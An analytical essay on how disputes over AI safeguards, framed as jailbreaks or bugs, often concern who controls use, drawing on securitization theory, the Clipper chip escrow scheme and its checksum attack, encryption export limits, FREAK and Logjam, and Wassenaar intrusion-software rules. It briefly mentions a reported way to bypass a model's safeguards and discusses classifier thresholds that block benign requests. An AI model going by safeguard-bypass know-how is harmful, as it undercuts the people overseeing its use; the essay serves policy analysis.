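# When disputes over AI safeguards are political: how the language of jailbreaks, bugs and security flaws hides the question of who controls use

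## What makes a dispute over a safeguard political

A safeguard is any measure that limits what a system will do or who may use it. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) train models to refuse certain requests, run separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and write limits into contracts and terms of use. Governments also impose limits, such as export controls, which restrict giving goods, software or know-how to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Disputes over such limits are older than AI. Governments, companies and users fought over encryption software in the 1990s and later over phones and social media, and much of the vocabulary of those disputes is now used in arguments about chatbots.

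People argue about AI safeguards in mostly technical terms, such as bugs, flaws, vulnerabilities and jailbreaks (ways of getting a device or AI model to do what its maker's restrictions should prevent). In June 2026, for example, the US government cited national security when it ordered Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to shut foreign nationals out of its new model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. A senior official told Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that the company's handling of the problem had damaged the government's trust. Engineers can check whether a bypass exists and what it lets a user do, but not whether a government should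 be able to withdraw a product because of it, or how much trust a company has forfeited.

Technical framing presents a dispute as a question for engineers about whether a system works. This framing often fits, because safeguards do fail, sometimes dangerously, and then it is sensible to repair them. It misleads when the parties would still disagree after the repair.

### Does it work, what should it block, who decides

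Public argument over a safeguard tends to confuse these three questions. Whether the safeguard works can be tested. Testers send the system requests, only some of which it should block, and count its mistakes, or they spend weeks trying to break it. People can dispute a test's design, but more testing can usually narrow such disputes.

Cybersecurity shows why choosing what to block is a separate matter. In its 2026 account of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic sorted requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as writing ransomware, high-risk "dual use", low-risk "dual use", and benign tasks such as debugging. Dual-use work serves both attackers and defenders. Penetration testing, in which specialists break into a network with its owner's permission, falls in the high-risk group. Anthropic's policy was to block it until the company had better ways of limiting access to people it could trust.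 According to the company, the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization".

The text of a request doesn't show whether the sender is authorized. A hired tester and a thief can type the same request, and a more accurate classifier would not tell them apart. Somebody has to refuse both, serve both, or build a way to find out who is asking. Anthropic's policy even prohibits some things that defenders do regularly, such as evading detection software, because attackers do so much harm with them. A security professional who thinks that is wrong disagrees with the policy and has not found a bug.

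Anthropic drew those lines itself, invited criticism of them, and can redraw them. In August 2026, with advice from experts inside and outside the company, it revised the written rules on which content its biology classifier should block. It then retrained the classifier, which blocked many fewer benign requests as a result. The old classifier might have done very well in a test against the old rules and still left biologists unhappy.

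A dispute more clearly about authority arose in June, when developers complained that Fable 5 secretly restricted work on building frontier language models. Fortune (2026) reported that the company apologized ("We made the wrong tradeoff") and decided to make the restriction visible. Its spokesperson then turned to the "complex technical challenge" of building safeguards and warned that users might see more false positives. But a private company had limited other people's research without telling them, and making the limit more accurate would not have changed who set it.

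### The price of a stricter threshold

A classifier is a smaller automated system that sorts requests or outputs into allowed and blocked. In a common design, it scores each request and blocks those that score above a threshold. A false positive is a harmless request that it blocks, and a false negative is a harmful request that it lets through. Better training can reduce both errors at once, but with a given classifier, moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

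Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its operator can choose between two settings.

| | Standard setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests that it catches | 99% | 99.9% |
| Share of harmless requests that it blocks | 1% | 5% |
| Harmful requests stopped | 990 | 999 |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,990 | 49,950 |

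The stricter setting stops nine more harmful requests and blocks 39,960 more harmless ones, or 4,440 harmless requests for each additional harmful one. Even the standard setting blocks an average of about ten harmless requests for every harmful one, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1.

Let H be the damage from one harmful request that gets through, and C the harm from refusing one harmless request. The stricter setting is worth adopting if 9H is greater than 39,960C, or H is more than 4,440 times C. Testing can establish that threshold, but not the values of H and C. H might be enormous if the request could help to black out a city, and modest if it could only help to deface a website. C is trivial for a student who can rephrase a question, and much larger for a hospital engineer in the middle of an attack. Users bear C, while most of those who would suffer H have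 never used the service. Someone has to choose on behalf of both groups, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer the company, its customers or the state for that job.

The figure of 4,440 also depends on how many requests count as harmful, which is again a question of what to block. Suppose the operator adopted a broader definition, under which 10,000 of the million requests were harmful, and the error rates stayed the same. The stricter setting would then block only 440 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one it caught, about a tenth as many as before, with no change in the software.

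Purely technical disputes are possible here too. A 99% catch rate is measured on a fixed set of requests, but attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made a hundred attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be much higher or lower, and people can find out only by attacking the system.

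Users usually can't see how a company has chosen to set a safeguard, but Anthropic described its choice for Fable 5. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knew were probably benign, and made this "safety margin" much larger than at any earlier launch. A classifier that blocks a benign request within the margin is therefore working as intended. Anthropic expected these refusals to frustrate people, but accepted that so it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

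### Securitization and technification

Well before chatbots, scholars of international relations studied how technical language takes questions out of politics. The central text here is Hansen and Nissenbaum's 2009 paper *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*. It starts from the work of Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues, who treat "security" as a speech act, an utterance that does something. In the process they call securitization, an official declares that some danger threatens the nation's survival, and if the audience accepts this, the official gains room to act quickly and break rules that would otherwise hold.

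It places public issues on a spectrum. At one end are nonpoliticized issues, which attract little attention and which officials handle by consensus and technical measures. Politicized issues draw public scrutiny and competing policies. At the other end, securitized issues become emergencies, and people stop debating them as political questions. Computer security in the engineers' sense, meaning programs with few serious bugs and systems that outsiders cannot easily penetrate, falls near the nonpoliticized end. Hansen and Nissenbaum describe "cyber security" as computer security plus securitization.

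Hansen and Nissenbaum argue that the public relied on experts to judge cyber threats because the great disasters in official warnings had not happened, which left no past case of that size to judge by. Few outsiders had the knowledge to check the experts' claims, and military and commercial secrecy kept much of the evidence from those who did. Leaving a danger described as so grave to amateurs looked reckless, so authority passed to technical experts. But handing them the whole issue assumes that technology serves a neutral aim on which everyone agrees, and that only the means are left to work out. Hansen and Nissenbaum use the term "technification" for presenting an issue as one that only technical experts can judge, which removes it from political argument. Technification also shields the emergency from criticism, because people notice when a government claims special powers in the name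 of security but notice less when the same policy is presented as engineering. They describe the result as "a double move out of the political realm".

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that the aim is neutral. Someone can accept that the danger is real, that outsiders lack the knowledge and that experts are indispensable, and still think experts should report what they find and leave the aims open. This is no reason to distrust engineers' judgment on engineering questions.

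Securitization theory gives a reason to be careful about how such disputes end. Its founders generally prefer desecuritization, the return of an issue to ordinary public debate. Hansen and Nissenbaum point out that technification can look similar because it also ends the talk of emergency, but it doesn't open a debate. If a government and a company settle a quarrel by agreeing on a testing protocol, they may calm everyone down without giving anyone else a say.

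Hansen and Nissenbaum's case study is the wave of attacks on Estonian websites in April and May 2007, which brought down the sites of the president, parliament, news media and the two largest banks. The attacks followed a dispute over a Soviet war memorial that Estonian authorities had moved out of a park in Tallinn. Many in the ethnic Russian minority protested the move, and the clashes ended with 1,300 arrests and one death. Estonian officials called the attacks terrorism. In Hansen and Nissenbaum's reading, the government's account in the international press then left out whatever grievances the protesters had, and the problem became one for computer experts, who would strengthen the defenses and trace the offenders.

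The same case shows that the need for technical evidence can limit a political claim. Estonian officials blamed the Kremlin, but nobody produced a technical trace to the Russian state that others accepted, and NATO and the European Union did not endorse the accusation. This is hard to explain if all expert talk is a cover for power.

Later critics also objected to what the framework leaves out. McDonald's *Securitization and the Construction of Security* argues that it neglects why some claims of threat resonate with particular communities, and who gains or loses the standing to make them. This matters for safeguards because a ministry, a large company and an anonymous user may report the same flaw and receive very different responses. A contributor to the international relations blog Duck of Minerva complained that securitization describes a process but falls well short of a full causal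 theory. Applications of the idea show this weakness. *The Securitization of Cyberspace through Technification* (Schwarz, 2016) finds technical framing throughout US policy documents from the Clinton and Bush years, but such documents are much stronger evidence of how officials talked than of whether their language made the public defer to them.

Léonard and Kaunert report a consensus that the theory's original version left several parts of the process underdeveloped. Hansen and Nissenbaum concede a Western, liberal bias in their choice of cases and a problem of "silent security". People under a repressive government may be unable to voice a threat, so studying speech will miss them. Scholars also argue bitterly about the theory's foundations. Alison Howell and Melanie Richter-Montpetit charged in 2019 that it rests on racist thought, and Wæver and Buzan reject both the charge and the analysis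 behind it on CRIC's page *Racism and Security Studies*.

Lacy and Prince's *Securitization and the Global Politics of Cybersecurity* offers the most useful correction for disputes over AI. They agree that scholars should expose inflated threats but regard that as only a first step, since technical framing can also hide real dangers. They borrow the sociologist Ulrich Beck's phrase "organized irresponsibility" for what happens when officials, managers and researchers settle among themselves what counts as rational and safe, and they ask what such a group fails to see. A company that answers every worry about its AI with a benchmark score may be technifying the dispute as much as an official who answers every objection with a classified briefing.

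### Politics in the design itself

Hansen and Nissenbaum write about how people talk about technology, while Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) is about the technology itself. He uses "politics" to mean "arrangements of power and authority in human associations", and he argues that technical things can embody such arrangements in two ways.

Sometimes a design settles an issue that could have gone another way. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II put pneumatic molding machines into his reaper factory in Chicago, at a cost of about $500,000. Judged only on how well they worked, the machines were a failure. They made worse castings than the old process, at a higher cost, and the firm gave them up after three years. By then, though, they had served McCormick's purpose of destroying the union, because unskilled men could run them and he could get rid of the skilled workers who had organized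 it.

Such effects can occur without anyone planning them. University of California researchers developed a mechanical tomato harvester from the late 1940s onward. It saved about five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner knew of no one who thought this was the result of a plot.

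Other technologies leave less choice. An atom bomb requires a strict chain of command whoever owns it, and Winner accepts that this is a practical necessity. He worries that people extend this reasoning too readily, so that any appeal to liberty or justice is dismissed as impractical. He adds that people have the most freedom to choose when a system is new, and less as they invest money in it and form habits around it.

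Most AI safeguards look more like the harvester than the bomb, because the same classifier could run with another threshold and under another authority and still work. Some people think that sufficiently capable models are closer to the bomb and inherently require central control. That disagreement underlies many arguments that are nominally about jailbreaks.

Later research has cast doubt on Winner's most famous example. He wrote that Robert Moses, who built much of modern New York's roads and parks, made the overpasses on Long Island's parkways too low for buses to keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from Jones Beach. *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) traced the evidence for this motive to two interviews in a biography of Moses. In one, a planner described his discovery almost half a century after the event. Other routes led to the beaches, and American parkways barred buses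 and trucks anyway, so Moses could hardly have admitted them even if he had wanted to.

Joerges warns against inferring a motive from a design. His rebuttal does not refute Winner's broader claim, because the harvester had its effects without any hostile motive behind it. Joerges also found one apparent exception to the ban on buses, the parkway from Washington to Mount Vernon, which buses could use because the bus lobby won a long and heated debate. To find any politics in keeping buses off the other parkways, one would therefore examine the ban before measuring the bridges.

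### Four working questions

Four questions help in reading a particular case. They are working questions and not an established test, and each of them can mislead.

The perfect-fix question is whether the parties would still disagree if the safeguard worked exactly as designed. If they would, the dispute is at least partly about control. Fable 5's hidden restriction is a clear example, since the developers would have had the same complaint even if it had been enforced flawlessly. But perfect safeguards do not exist. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, so real parties argue about how much failure to tolerate, and two people who would both welcome a perfect safeguard can still disagree about that. Demanding perfection can also be a way to seek control, because a standard that nobody can meet amounts to a ban.

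When some users are exempt from a safeguard, someone has judged the capability acceptable in certain hands, and the dispute turns to how users qualify. Claude Mythos 5, for example, runs on the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Such an exemption does not show favoritism. Pharmacists have good reasons to be allowed to handle drugs that their customers may not, and a partner with a security team and a contract may be a smaller risk than an anonymous user.

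If a regulator acts against one product and leaves a similar one alone, the flaw cannot be the whole explanation. The other reasons may be mundane. Officials may act in haste, hear about one flaw before another, lack staff, or know of a difference that they cannot publish. Whether two systems are comparable is partly a technical question, and testers can learn a lot about it by giving both systems the same task and comparing the results.

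The remedy each side would accept also helps show whether a dispute is political. Someone who would be content with a patch probably has a technical complaint, while someone who wants a veto over future releases or different contract terms has a complaint about authority. This test can mislead, because parties sometimes bluff by asking for more than they want. A dispute that wasn't technical can also end with a patch, because the patch lets everyone back down without losing face.

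A hostile motive does not show that a technical finding is false. A rival company or an angry official may have strong reasons to exaggerate a real flaw, and the way to check is to repeat the test. A correct finding also does not give the person who made it the authority to decide what happens next.

Most disputes mix claims that a test can settle with claims that it can't. In the threshold example, a company might claim that its classifier misses one harmful request in a hundred, a customer might complain that it refuses too much ordinary work, and an official might insist that the state should choose the setting. A test can check the company's figure and measure how much ordinary work the classifier refuses, but it can't settle how much refusal is too much or who should choose the setting. All three people may describe their complaint as a flaw in the safeguard, and one person may make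 all three claims in the same speech. It is usually easier to sort the claims one at a time than to label the whole dispute.

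## Key escrow and the export of encryption, 1993 to 2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Few people outside government worked with it until the 1970s. By the early 1990s, telephone and software companies wanted to sell encryption to the public, and US officials tried to shape those products. They offered industry a strong cipher with a built-in way for the government to read the messages, and they refused export licenses for most strong ciphers that lacked one.

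The offer began in 1992, when AT&T announced a device that would sit between a phone and its handset and encrypt calls. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, tells the story in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). Officials feared that criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and creates American ones, hurriedly designed a replacement for the device's encryption. AT&T agreed to use the replacement, and the government agreed to buy many of the altered devices. The original model soon disappeared from the market.

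### The government's case

The White House announced the replacement, the Clipper chip, on April 16, 1993. The White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993) argued that encryption could frustrate lawful wiretaps at home and, once exported, thwart foreign intelligence work. Police could already tap phones with a court order, but those taps would be useless if every call were unreadable. Officials insisted that the chip created no new authority to listen to calls.

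Denning and Smid made the same case in *Key Escrowing Today*. Smid managed the key escrow program, and Denning reviewed it as an outside expert. They called court-ordered interception essential to fighting organized crime, drug trafficking and terrorism. The main argument for export controls was that they protected intelligence gathering. A State Department official told a court that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use exported encryption products to hide messages that the United States needed to read.

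The offer had real value for ordinary users, and nothing about it was obviously a pretext. The chip's cipher, Skipjack, used 80-bit keys, while the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's existing public cipher, used 56-bit keys. An attacker trying every key would have about 17 million times as many to try with Skipjack.

### How the escrow worked

At the start of a call, the two devices agreed on a new 80-bit session key, and Skipjack encrypted the conversation with it. Each chip also sent a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field. The first 80 bits held the session key, encrypted with a "unit key" unique to that chip, another 32 held the chip's serial number, and the other 16 held a checksum. The chip then encrypted the whole field with a "family key" common to all such chips.

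To read a call, investigators would go through these steps:

1. They record the call and its access field, and use the family key to uncover the serial number.
2. They present the number and proof of legal authority to two escrow agents, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a division of the Treasury. Each agent holds one component of the unit key.
3. They combine the components. Each is a random-looking string as long as the key itself, so one agent alone knows nothing useful.
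4. With the unit key they decrypt the session key, and with the session key they decrypt the call.

A unit key could decrypt every call that its chip encrypted, so investigators had to erase it when their authority to listen expired. The NSA kept Skipjack secret and sealed it in tamper-resistant hardware, because anyone who knew the cipher could have built a version without the access field. For the same reason, a receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it detected a valid field.

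NIST asked for public comments before it adopted the scheme as a voluntary federal standard. *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) records that nearly all the companies and individuals who replied opposed it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, had collected and forwarded 225 of their 298 comments, so they were not a random sample. In 210 of the 320 total submissions, which included some from government bodies, commenters worried that escrow might infringe individual rights, and some of them said the government could not be an independent holder of keys. NIST replied that these were "policy issues separate from the technical aspects" of the standard.

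That division of labor was partly fair, because the Attorney General, not NIST, chose the escrow agents. But the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, also decided that public comment on who would hold the keys was unnecessary. The officials who invited comments ruled the main objection out of scope and then approved the standard on its technical merits, which is a clear example of what Hansen and Nissenbaum call technification.

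### Forty-two minutes

Blaze noticed that most questions about escrow were either political ("why should we trust the government to hold our keys?") or impossible to answer without classified information. He picked one he could answer by testing the hardware: what stopped people from using the cipher while withholding the access field? The NSA lent him prototype cards, built for encrypting email and files, and agreed that he could publish whatever he found.

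The receiving chip did not know the sender's unit key, so it could test only the access field's checksum, not whether the field held the real session key. The 16-bit checksum had 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit string would pass about once in that many tries, and the sender could test guesses on their own card. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) reported that each try took about 38 milliseconds. At that rate, it would take about 42 minutes on average to find a field that the receiver would accept but that would give a wiretapper only random bits.

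A 42-minute wait was too long for connecting a phone call, but workable for an email or a stored file. Sixty cards working in parallel could cut the wait to under 45 seconds. Two users who both wanted to evade escrow had an even easier way. The receiver's chip could generate a field and feed it back to itself, so the sender never had to transmit one.

The *New York Times* reported the attack at the top of its front page as a "flaw" in the wiretapping plan. NIST objected to the word. In replies that Ferguson (1994) forwarded to a mailing list in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*, the agency said the designers had understood the attack and accepted it. Industry had opposed any checksum and accepted one only if the LEAF stayed within 128 bits. The session key took 80 bits, and the designers had lengthened the serial number from 25 bits to 32 to make room for more manufacturers, which left 16 bits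 for the checksum. The agency added that the attack did not affect callers' privacy.

Blaze agreed about the callers, and even wrote that his techniques made their conversations more secure in some sense, because they removed the access field as a point of attack. So the short checksum was a defect for wiretappers but an improvement for callers who didn't want the police listening. NIST's defense was strong for telephones, because AT&T's device gave users no way to test guesses and timed out if a valid field didn't arrive quickly. The defense was weaker for the email cards, where delay mattered much less.

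Engineers could have repaired the flaw. Blaze proposed lengthening the checksum to 32 or 64 bits. At the speed he measured, one card would have needed about five years to defeat a 32-bit checksum and about 22 billion years to defeat a 64-bit one. The NSA planned to make production cards pause or lock after receiving too many invalid access fields, though Blaze warned that a saboteur could trigger such a lock on purpose. *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, by Frankel and Yung, described further attacks and suggested better escrow designs.

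The perfect-fix question is most useful here. A repaired chip would have given the government exactly the access it wanted, and people who distrusted the government with their keys would have liked it less. The finding still hurt the plan, and reasonably so, because officials were asking the public to trust a secret design and one researcher with an ordinary workstation had defeated its main feature. But that is evidence about how well the designers had done their job, and a supporter of escrow could treat it as a reason to lengthen the checksum.

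Blaze later judged that escrow would have failed anyway. A growing database of keys would have attracted thieves, and the scheme required special hardware just as software was making encryption almost free. AT&T was the only company that built a full product around the chip.

### What 40, 56 and 128 bits meant

Americans could make and sell any encryption they liked at home, but they needed a State Department license to export it because the law classed encryption as a munition. In February 1994 the White House (1994) announced procedures to let products containing the Clipper chip go to most countries, so companies could avoid export restrictions by building in escrow. They could generally export mass-market software without escrow only if it used 40-bit keys.

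Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, and a 128-bit key has about 340 trillion trillion trillion. Yet 128-bit encryption typically takes little more computing than 40-bit. In January 1996 seven specialists worked out what it would cost an attacker to find a key by trying one after another, in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996).

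| Attacker's equipment | Average time for a 40-bit key | Average time for a 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 of reprogrammable chips | 12 minutes | A year and a half |
| $300,000 of reprogrammable chips | 24 seconds | 19 days |
| $300,000 of custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| $10 million of custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |

"Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security" (1996) recommended keys of at least 90 bits for new systems. Engineers had no reason of their own to choose 40 bits. The US government set that export limit, based roughly on how much secrecy it was willing to let foreigners buy.

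In August 1995, Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, publicly showed that the export version of Netscape, then the leading web browser, could be broken. He used 112 machines for eight days to decrypt one recorded session. Adam Back, Eric Young and David Byers had found the session's key two hours before him. Netscape put the cost at about $10,000 of computing, according to Newsbytes (1995), and pointed out that decrypting another session would take another eight days. In *press conf*, his posted answers for journalists, Doligez said that everyone who understood the details had known it was easy, and that "the only known 'flaw' in the system is the U.S. export regulations." Netscape already had a much stronger version but could not export it.

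A month later Ian Goldberg and David Wagner found a different kind of weakness in the same browser. Netscape generated its keys from values that an attacker could guess, so they could recover a key within a few hours on a single workstation. This was an unintended bug that also weakened the strong American version, and the company could fix it without the US government's permission.

The claims about DES could also be tested. US officials had said that governments could not decrypt DES, or that reading one message would take months on networks of computers worth millions of dollars. To check, EFF built a machine in under a year for less than $250,000. In July 1998 it found a DES key in 56 hours, testing 88 billion keys a second. The search was somewhat lucky, because it had covered only about a quarter of the possible keys, and an average search would have taken nearly five days. That is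 much slower than the three hours Blaze and colleagues had estimated for $300,000 of custom chips, but easily fast enough to refute the officials. In January 1999 the machine and a worldwide team of volunteers found a key in under 23 hours (EFF, 1999).

At its 1998 speed, the machine would take about six seconds on average to find a 40-bit key, and about 60 billion billion years to find a 128-bit key. Measurement thus showed that anyone who told customers DES would keep out a determined rival was wrong, but it didn't settle what to do about exports. An intelligence agency might have concluded, contrary to EFF, that exporting DES was fairly harmless because the agency could still break it.

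### Munitions on paper

The export rules depended on the medium. Printed source code, the human-readable text of a program, needed no license, but the same text on a floppy disk did. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) could therefore sell the complete design of its DES-cracking machine abroad as a book, but it feared prosecution if it put the book online. In 1995 MIT Press published the source code of PGP, a popular encryption program, as a book, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a later printed version back into working software. Adam Back wrote a well-known cipher in a few lines of code, and people wore it on T-shirts labeled as munitions. The wearers were mocking the legal category, and the shirts showed nothing about the cipher's strength. Officials partly conceded the difficulty of separating print from software when they reserved the right to restrict printed code that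 was easy to scan.

Daniel Bernstein challenged the export rules on encryption in court. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had devised an encryption method called Snuffle, partly to make a political point. The rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, a common tool for condensing data, and Snuffle turned any suitable hash function into encryption. He asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department told him he would need a license for his academic paper, his source code and his instructions in English. It dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued.

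In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges sided with Bernstein. The government argued that it was regulating the function of code rather than its expression, because code can control a computer without informing anybody. The majority answered that people write source code for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it as mathematicians use equations. They therefore held that requiring a license before publication was a prior restraint on speech. Officials had unlimited discretion and could delay a decision indefinitely by referring a case to the President, and no court could review their decisions.

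Judge Nelson dissented. He accepted that Bernstein was expressing ideas, but thought the law should treat encryption code as a tool because most people who export it want to use it and have no interest in any message it contains. The majority ruled narrowly, and did not say that all software is speech or that the government could never restrict encryption products. Snuffle's quality as a cipher made no difference to either side. The dispute over when code is a tool and when it is a publication returned in 2013, when governments put "intrusion software" under export control.

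### What the experts would and would not decide

Congress had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study encryption policy. Of the 16 committee members, 13 had clearance to see secret material, and they concluded that the public could debate the policy reasonably without it. This gave people an answer to officials who said "if you knew what we know". The committee's chairman, the law professor Kenneth Dam, called the problem "a crisis of policy, rather than a technology crisis", according to Tech Monitor.

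The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) sided fully with neither camp. It recommended that no law bar any form of encryption within the United States, and that products using 56-bit DES be easy to export. But it favored relaxing export controls rather than abolishing them, to give intelligence agencies time to adjust. It advised the government to try escrow for its own purposes but not to promote it aggressively to others, because nobody had run such a system on a large scale or shown that it would solve the most serious problems police faced. The committee also rejected framing the debate as security against privacy, because encryption that stops industrial spies and protects power grids also serves national security.

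By then officials were promoting "key recovery", a looser form of escrow in which companies or other private parties might hold the keys. Eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze, replied in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997). They took the government's requirements as given, including fast access at any hour and without the user's knowledge, and concluded that a system that met them would cost a great deal, create new targets for thieves and corrupt insiders, and require engineering on a scale that nobody knew how to manage securely.

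Some of the security risk follows from the access requirements themselves. Denning and Smid gave two hours as the goal for deciphering a call once the escrow agents had the paperwork. Keys that staff can fetch within two hours are easier to steal than keys in a vault that takes a week to open. This technical objection was strong in its own right and not a cover for politics. But it was still an estimate of the system's drawbacks, and the eleven experts declined to endorse or condemn any particular law. Someone who valued wiretaps highly enough could accept their technical analysis and still want the system.

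### Why the rules gave way in 2000

On January 14, 2000, new rules let companies export mass-market products with strong encryption after a technical review, and largely exempted publicly available source code from export controls. People have credited the codebreakers, the software industry and the courts with the change.

The timing is some evidence that the codebreakers' demonstrations changed export policy. The administration announced easier export of 56-bit products in September 1998, two months after EFF's machine won its contest. But the National Research Council had recommended that change in 1996, and proof that exported encryption was weak did not undermine a policy meant to keep it weak. The demonstrations probably did more to change what customers would buy. Once a bank in Frankfurt knew that a small nonprofit could break DES, it had reason not to buy from an American company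 that could export nothing stronger.

The argument for crediting the courts is that the government seemed to retreat whenever it was about to lose. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) describes a government strategy of easing rules that judges looked likely to strike down and promising not to prosecute. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. Cohn's *Bernstein case remanded to panel* (2000) told supporters that the court then sent the case back to the panel because of the January 2000 rules, and the larger group never heard it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that Bernstein finally lost in 2003 for lack of standing. Pressure from the courts is a good explanation for the exemption of public source code but a weak one for the freedom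 to export finished commercial products, because the panel had deliberately said little about them.

Pressure from industry probably drove the loosening of export controls as a whole, while litigation shaped the rules for source code. The National Research Council had warned that the controls would help foreign competitors, and by 1999 more than 250 members of the House of Representatives had signed on to a bill to loosen them. The White House announced the coming change that September, while the bill was pending and the Bernstein opinion was still in force, so the effects of the two pressures can't be separated by dates alone. The government never conceded that it had no right to control encryption, and it kept the technical review and its bans on exports to a few countries.

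Some of the officials' fears proved exaggerated, at least for a while. In 2011, Blaze cited the latest federal count of criminal wiretaps, in which investigators had met encryption in 6 of 3,194 cases, and it had not kept them from the evidence in any of the six. Those figures don't cover foreign intelligence, which had been the stronger argument for export controls, though outsiders could not check it.

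### The export ciphers that stayed

Web servers and browsers agree on a cipher at the start of each secure connection. In the 1990s programmers gave them weak export options so that American and foreign versions could talk to each other, and many of those options were still there 15 years after the rules changed. The export versions limited the public keys that protect this first exchange to 512 bits. (Public keys have to be much longer than the keys discussed above for the same strength.)

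In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack they called FREAK. An attacker positioned between a browser and a server changed the browser's request to ask for export-grade encryption. The server replied with a 512-bit key, which a bug made several major browsers accept even though they had not requested it. Breaking such a key took several hours and about $100 of rented computing, and many servers used the same key for long periods. More than a third of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates would still supply export keys.

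Logjam, which another team disclosed in May, exploited a weakness in the protocol itself, so it worked even when the browser had no bug. The server didn't sign its choice of cipher, so the browser couldn't tell that an attacker had downgraded the connection. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable, and most of those used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of computation on that prime, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute.

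The export rules were only partly to blame for this exposure. Companies had 15 years to delete the old options, and FREAK also depended on careless programming. The researchers measured how many sites were exposed, but nobody knows how many connections criminals or spies broke this way. Still, programmers had added the weak options to comply with a limit on the encryption foreigners could get, and in 2015 those options endangered Americans too. At the time, officials in Washington and London were again asking for exceptional access.

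## Export controls on hacking tools and AI chips, 2013 to 2026

The United States relaxed its encryption rules in 2000 but kept export controls, and governments have since applied them to other technologies. In December 2013 a group of governments restricted software for breaking into computers, and in October 2022 Washington restricted chips for training AI. Officials defined both limits in technical terms, such as what a program does to a computer or how many operations a chip performs per second. The definition of hacking tools had a drafting fault that specialists could identify and largely fix. The chip limits were much clearer, and people argued mainly about when the government should waive them.

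### Spyware sellers and the wording of 2013

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about forty governments, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe, that agree on lists of sensitive goods. Each member then licenses exports under its own law. In 2013, members added internet monitoring centers and the spyware that states plant on phones and computers, according to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements*. Campaigners wanted to stop companies from selling such tools to repressive governments. In March 2011, for instance, Egyptian protesters entered the offices of the state security service and found an offer to sell it FinFisher, a European spyware product.

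To put spyware on a list, the members defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also either extract or alter data, or change the normal path of a program so that the program runs instructions from outside. The members controlled the systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the "technology" for developing it, which in export law includes know-how such as a written explanation. According to Wiggin's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*, they did not propose to control intrusion software itself.

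Spyware has to get past a device's defenses and run its own instructions, but so does almost any working demonstration of a serious flaw. Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a phone made in Seoul. To show that it matters, she writes a short program that defeats one of the phone's protections and runs her code on it, then emails the manufacturer an explanation of how the program works. She has now sent abroad the know-how for developing intrusion software. An analyst who takes apart new malware has the same problem when sending notes to colleagues in another country, who may need them within hours during an attack.

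The rules also exempted information that was already public, so the researcher could publish her attack without a license. She might have needed one to warn the manufacturer privately before publishing, even though giving that warning first is safer.

### The American draft and the repair

In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015), the Commerce Department office that runs most US export controls, published a draft rule to carry out the agreement. It would have required a license to export the covered products to any country except Canada, with a presumption of refusal for products that supported attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker. Because export controls also apply to foreign nationals inside the United States, a company with an international security team might have needed licenses to hold internal meetings.

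The draft drew a "deluge" of comments, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*, many from people who expected it to discourage legitimate research. Sergey Bratus, a security researcher at Dartmouth College, wrote in his comment to the bureau that the language was overbroad and vague and would directly affect his work. He added that the bureau's attempts to clarify the rule had fixed neither problem (Bratus, 2015).

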